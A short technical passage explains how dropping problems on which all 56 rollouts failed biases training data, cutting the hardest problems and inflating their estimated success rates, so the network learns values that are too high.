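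The training data has the same gap. Wang and colleagues dropped the problems on which all 56 rollouts failed, about 10% of the total. This removes faulty problems, but also many that are merely hard. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 57% chance of being dropped. If it stays in, at least one rollout succeeded, so its average success rate in the data is 2.3%, more than twice the true value. The network is therefore trained on too few of the hardest problems and learns values for them that are too high.
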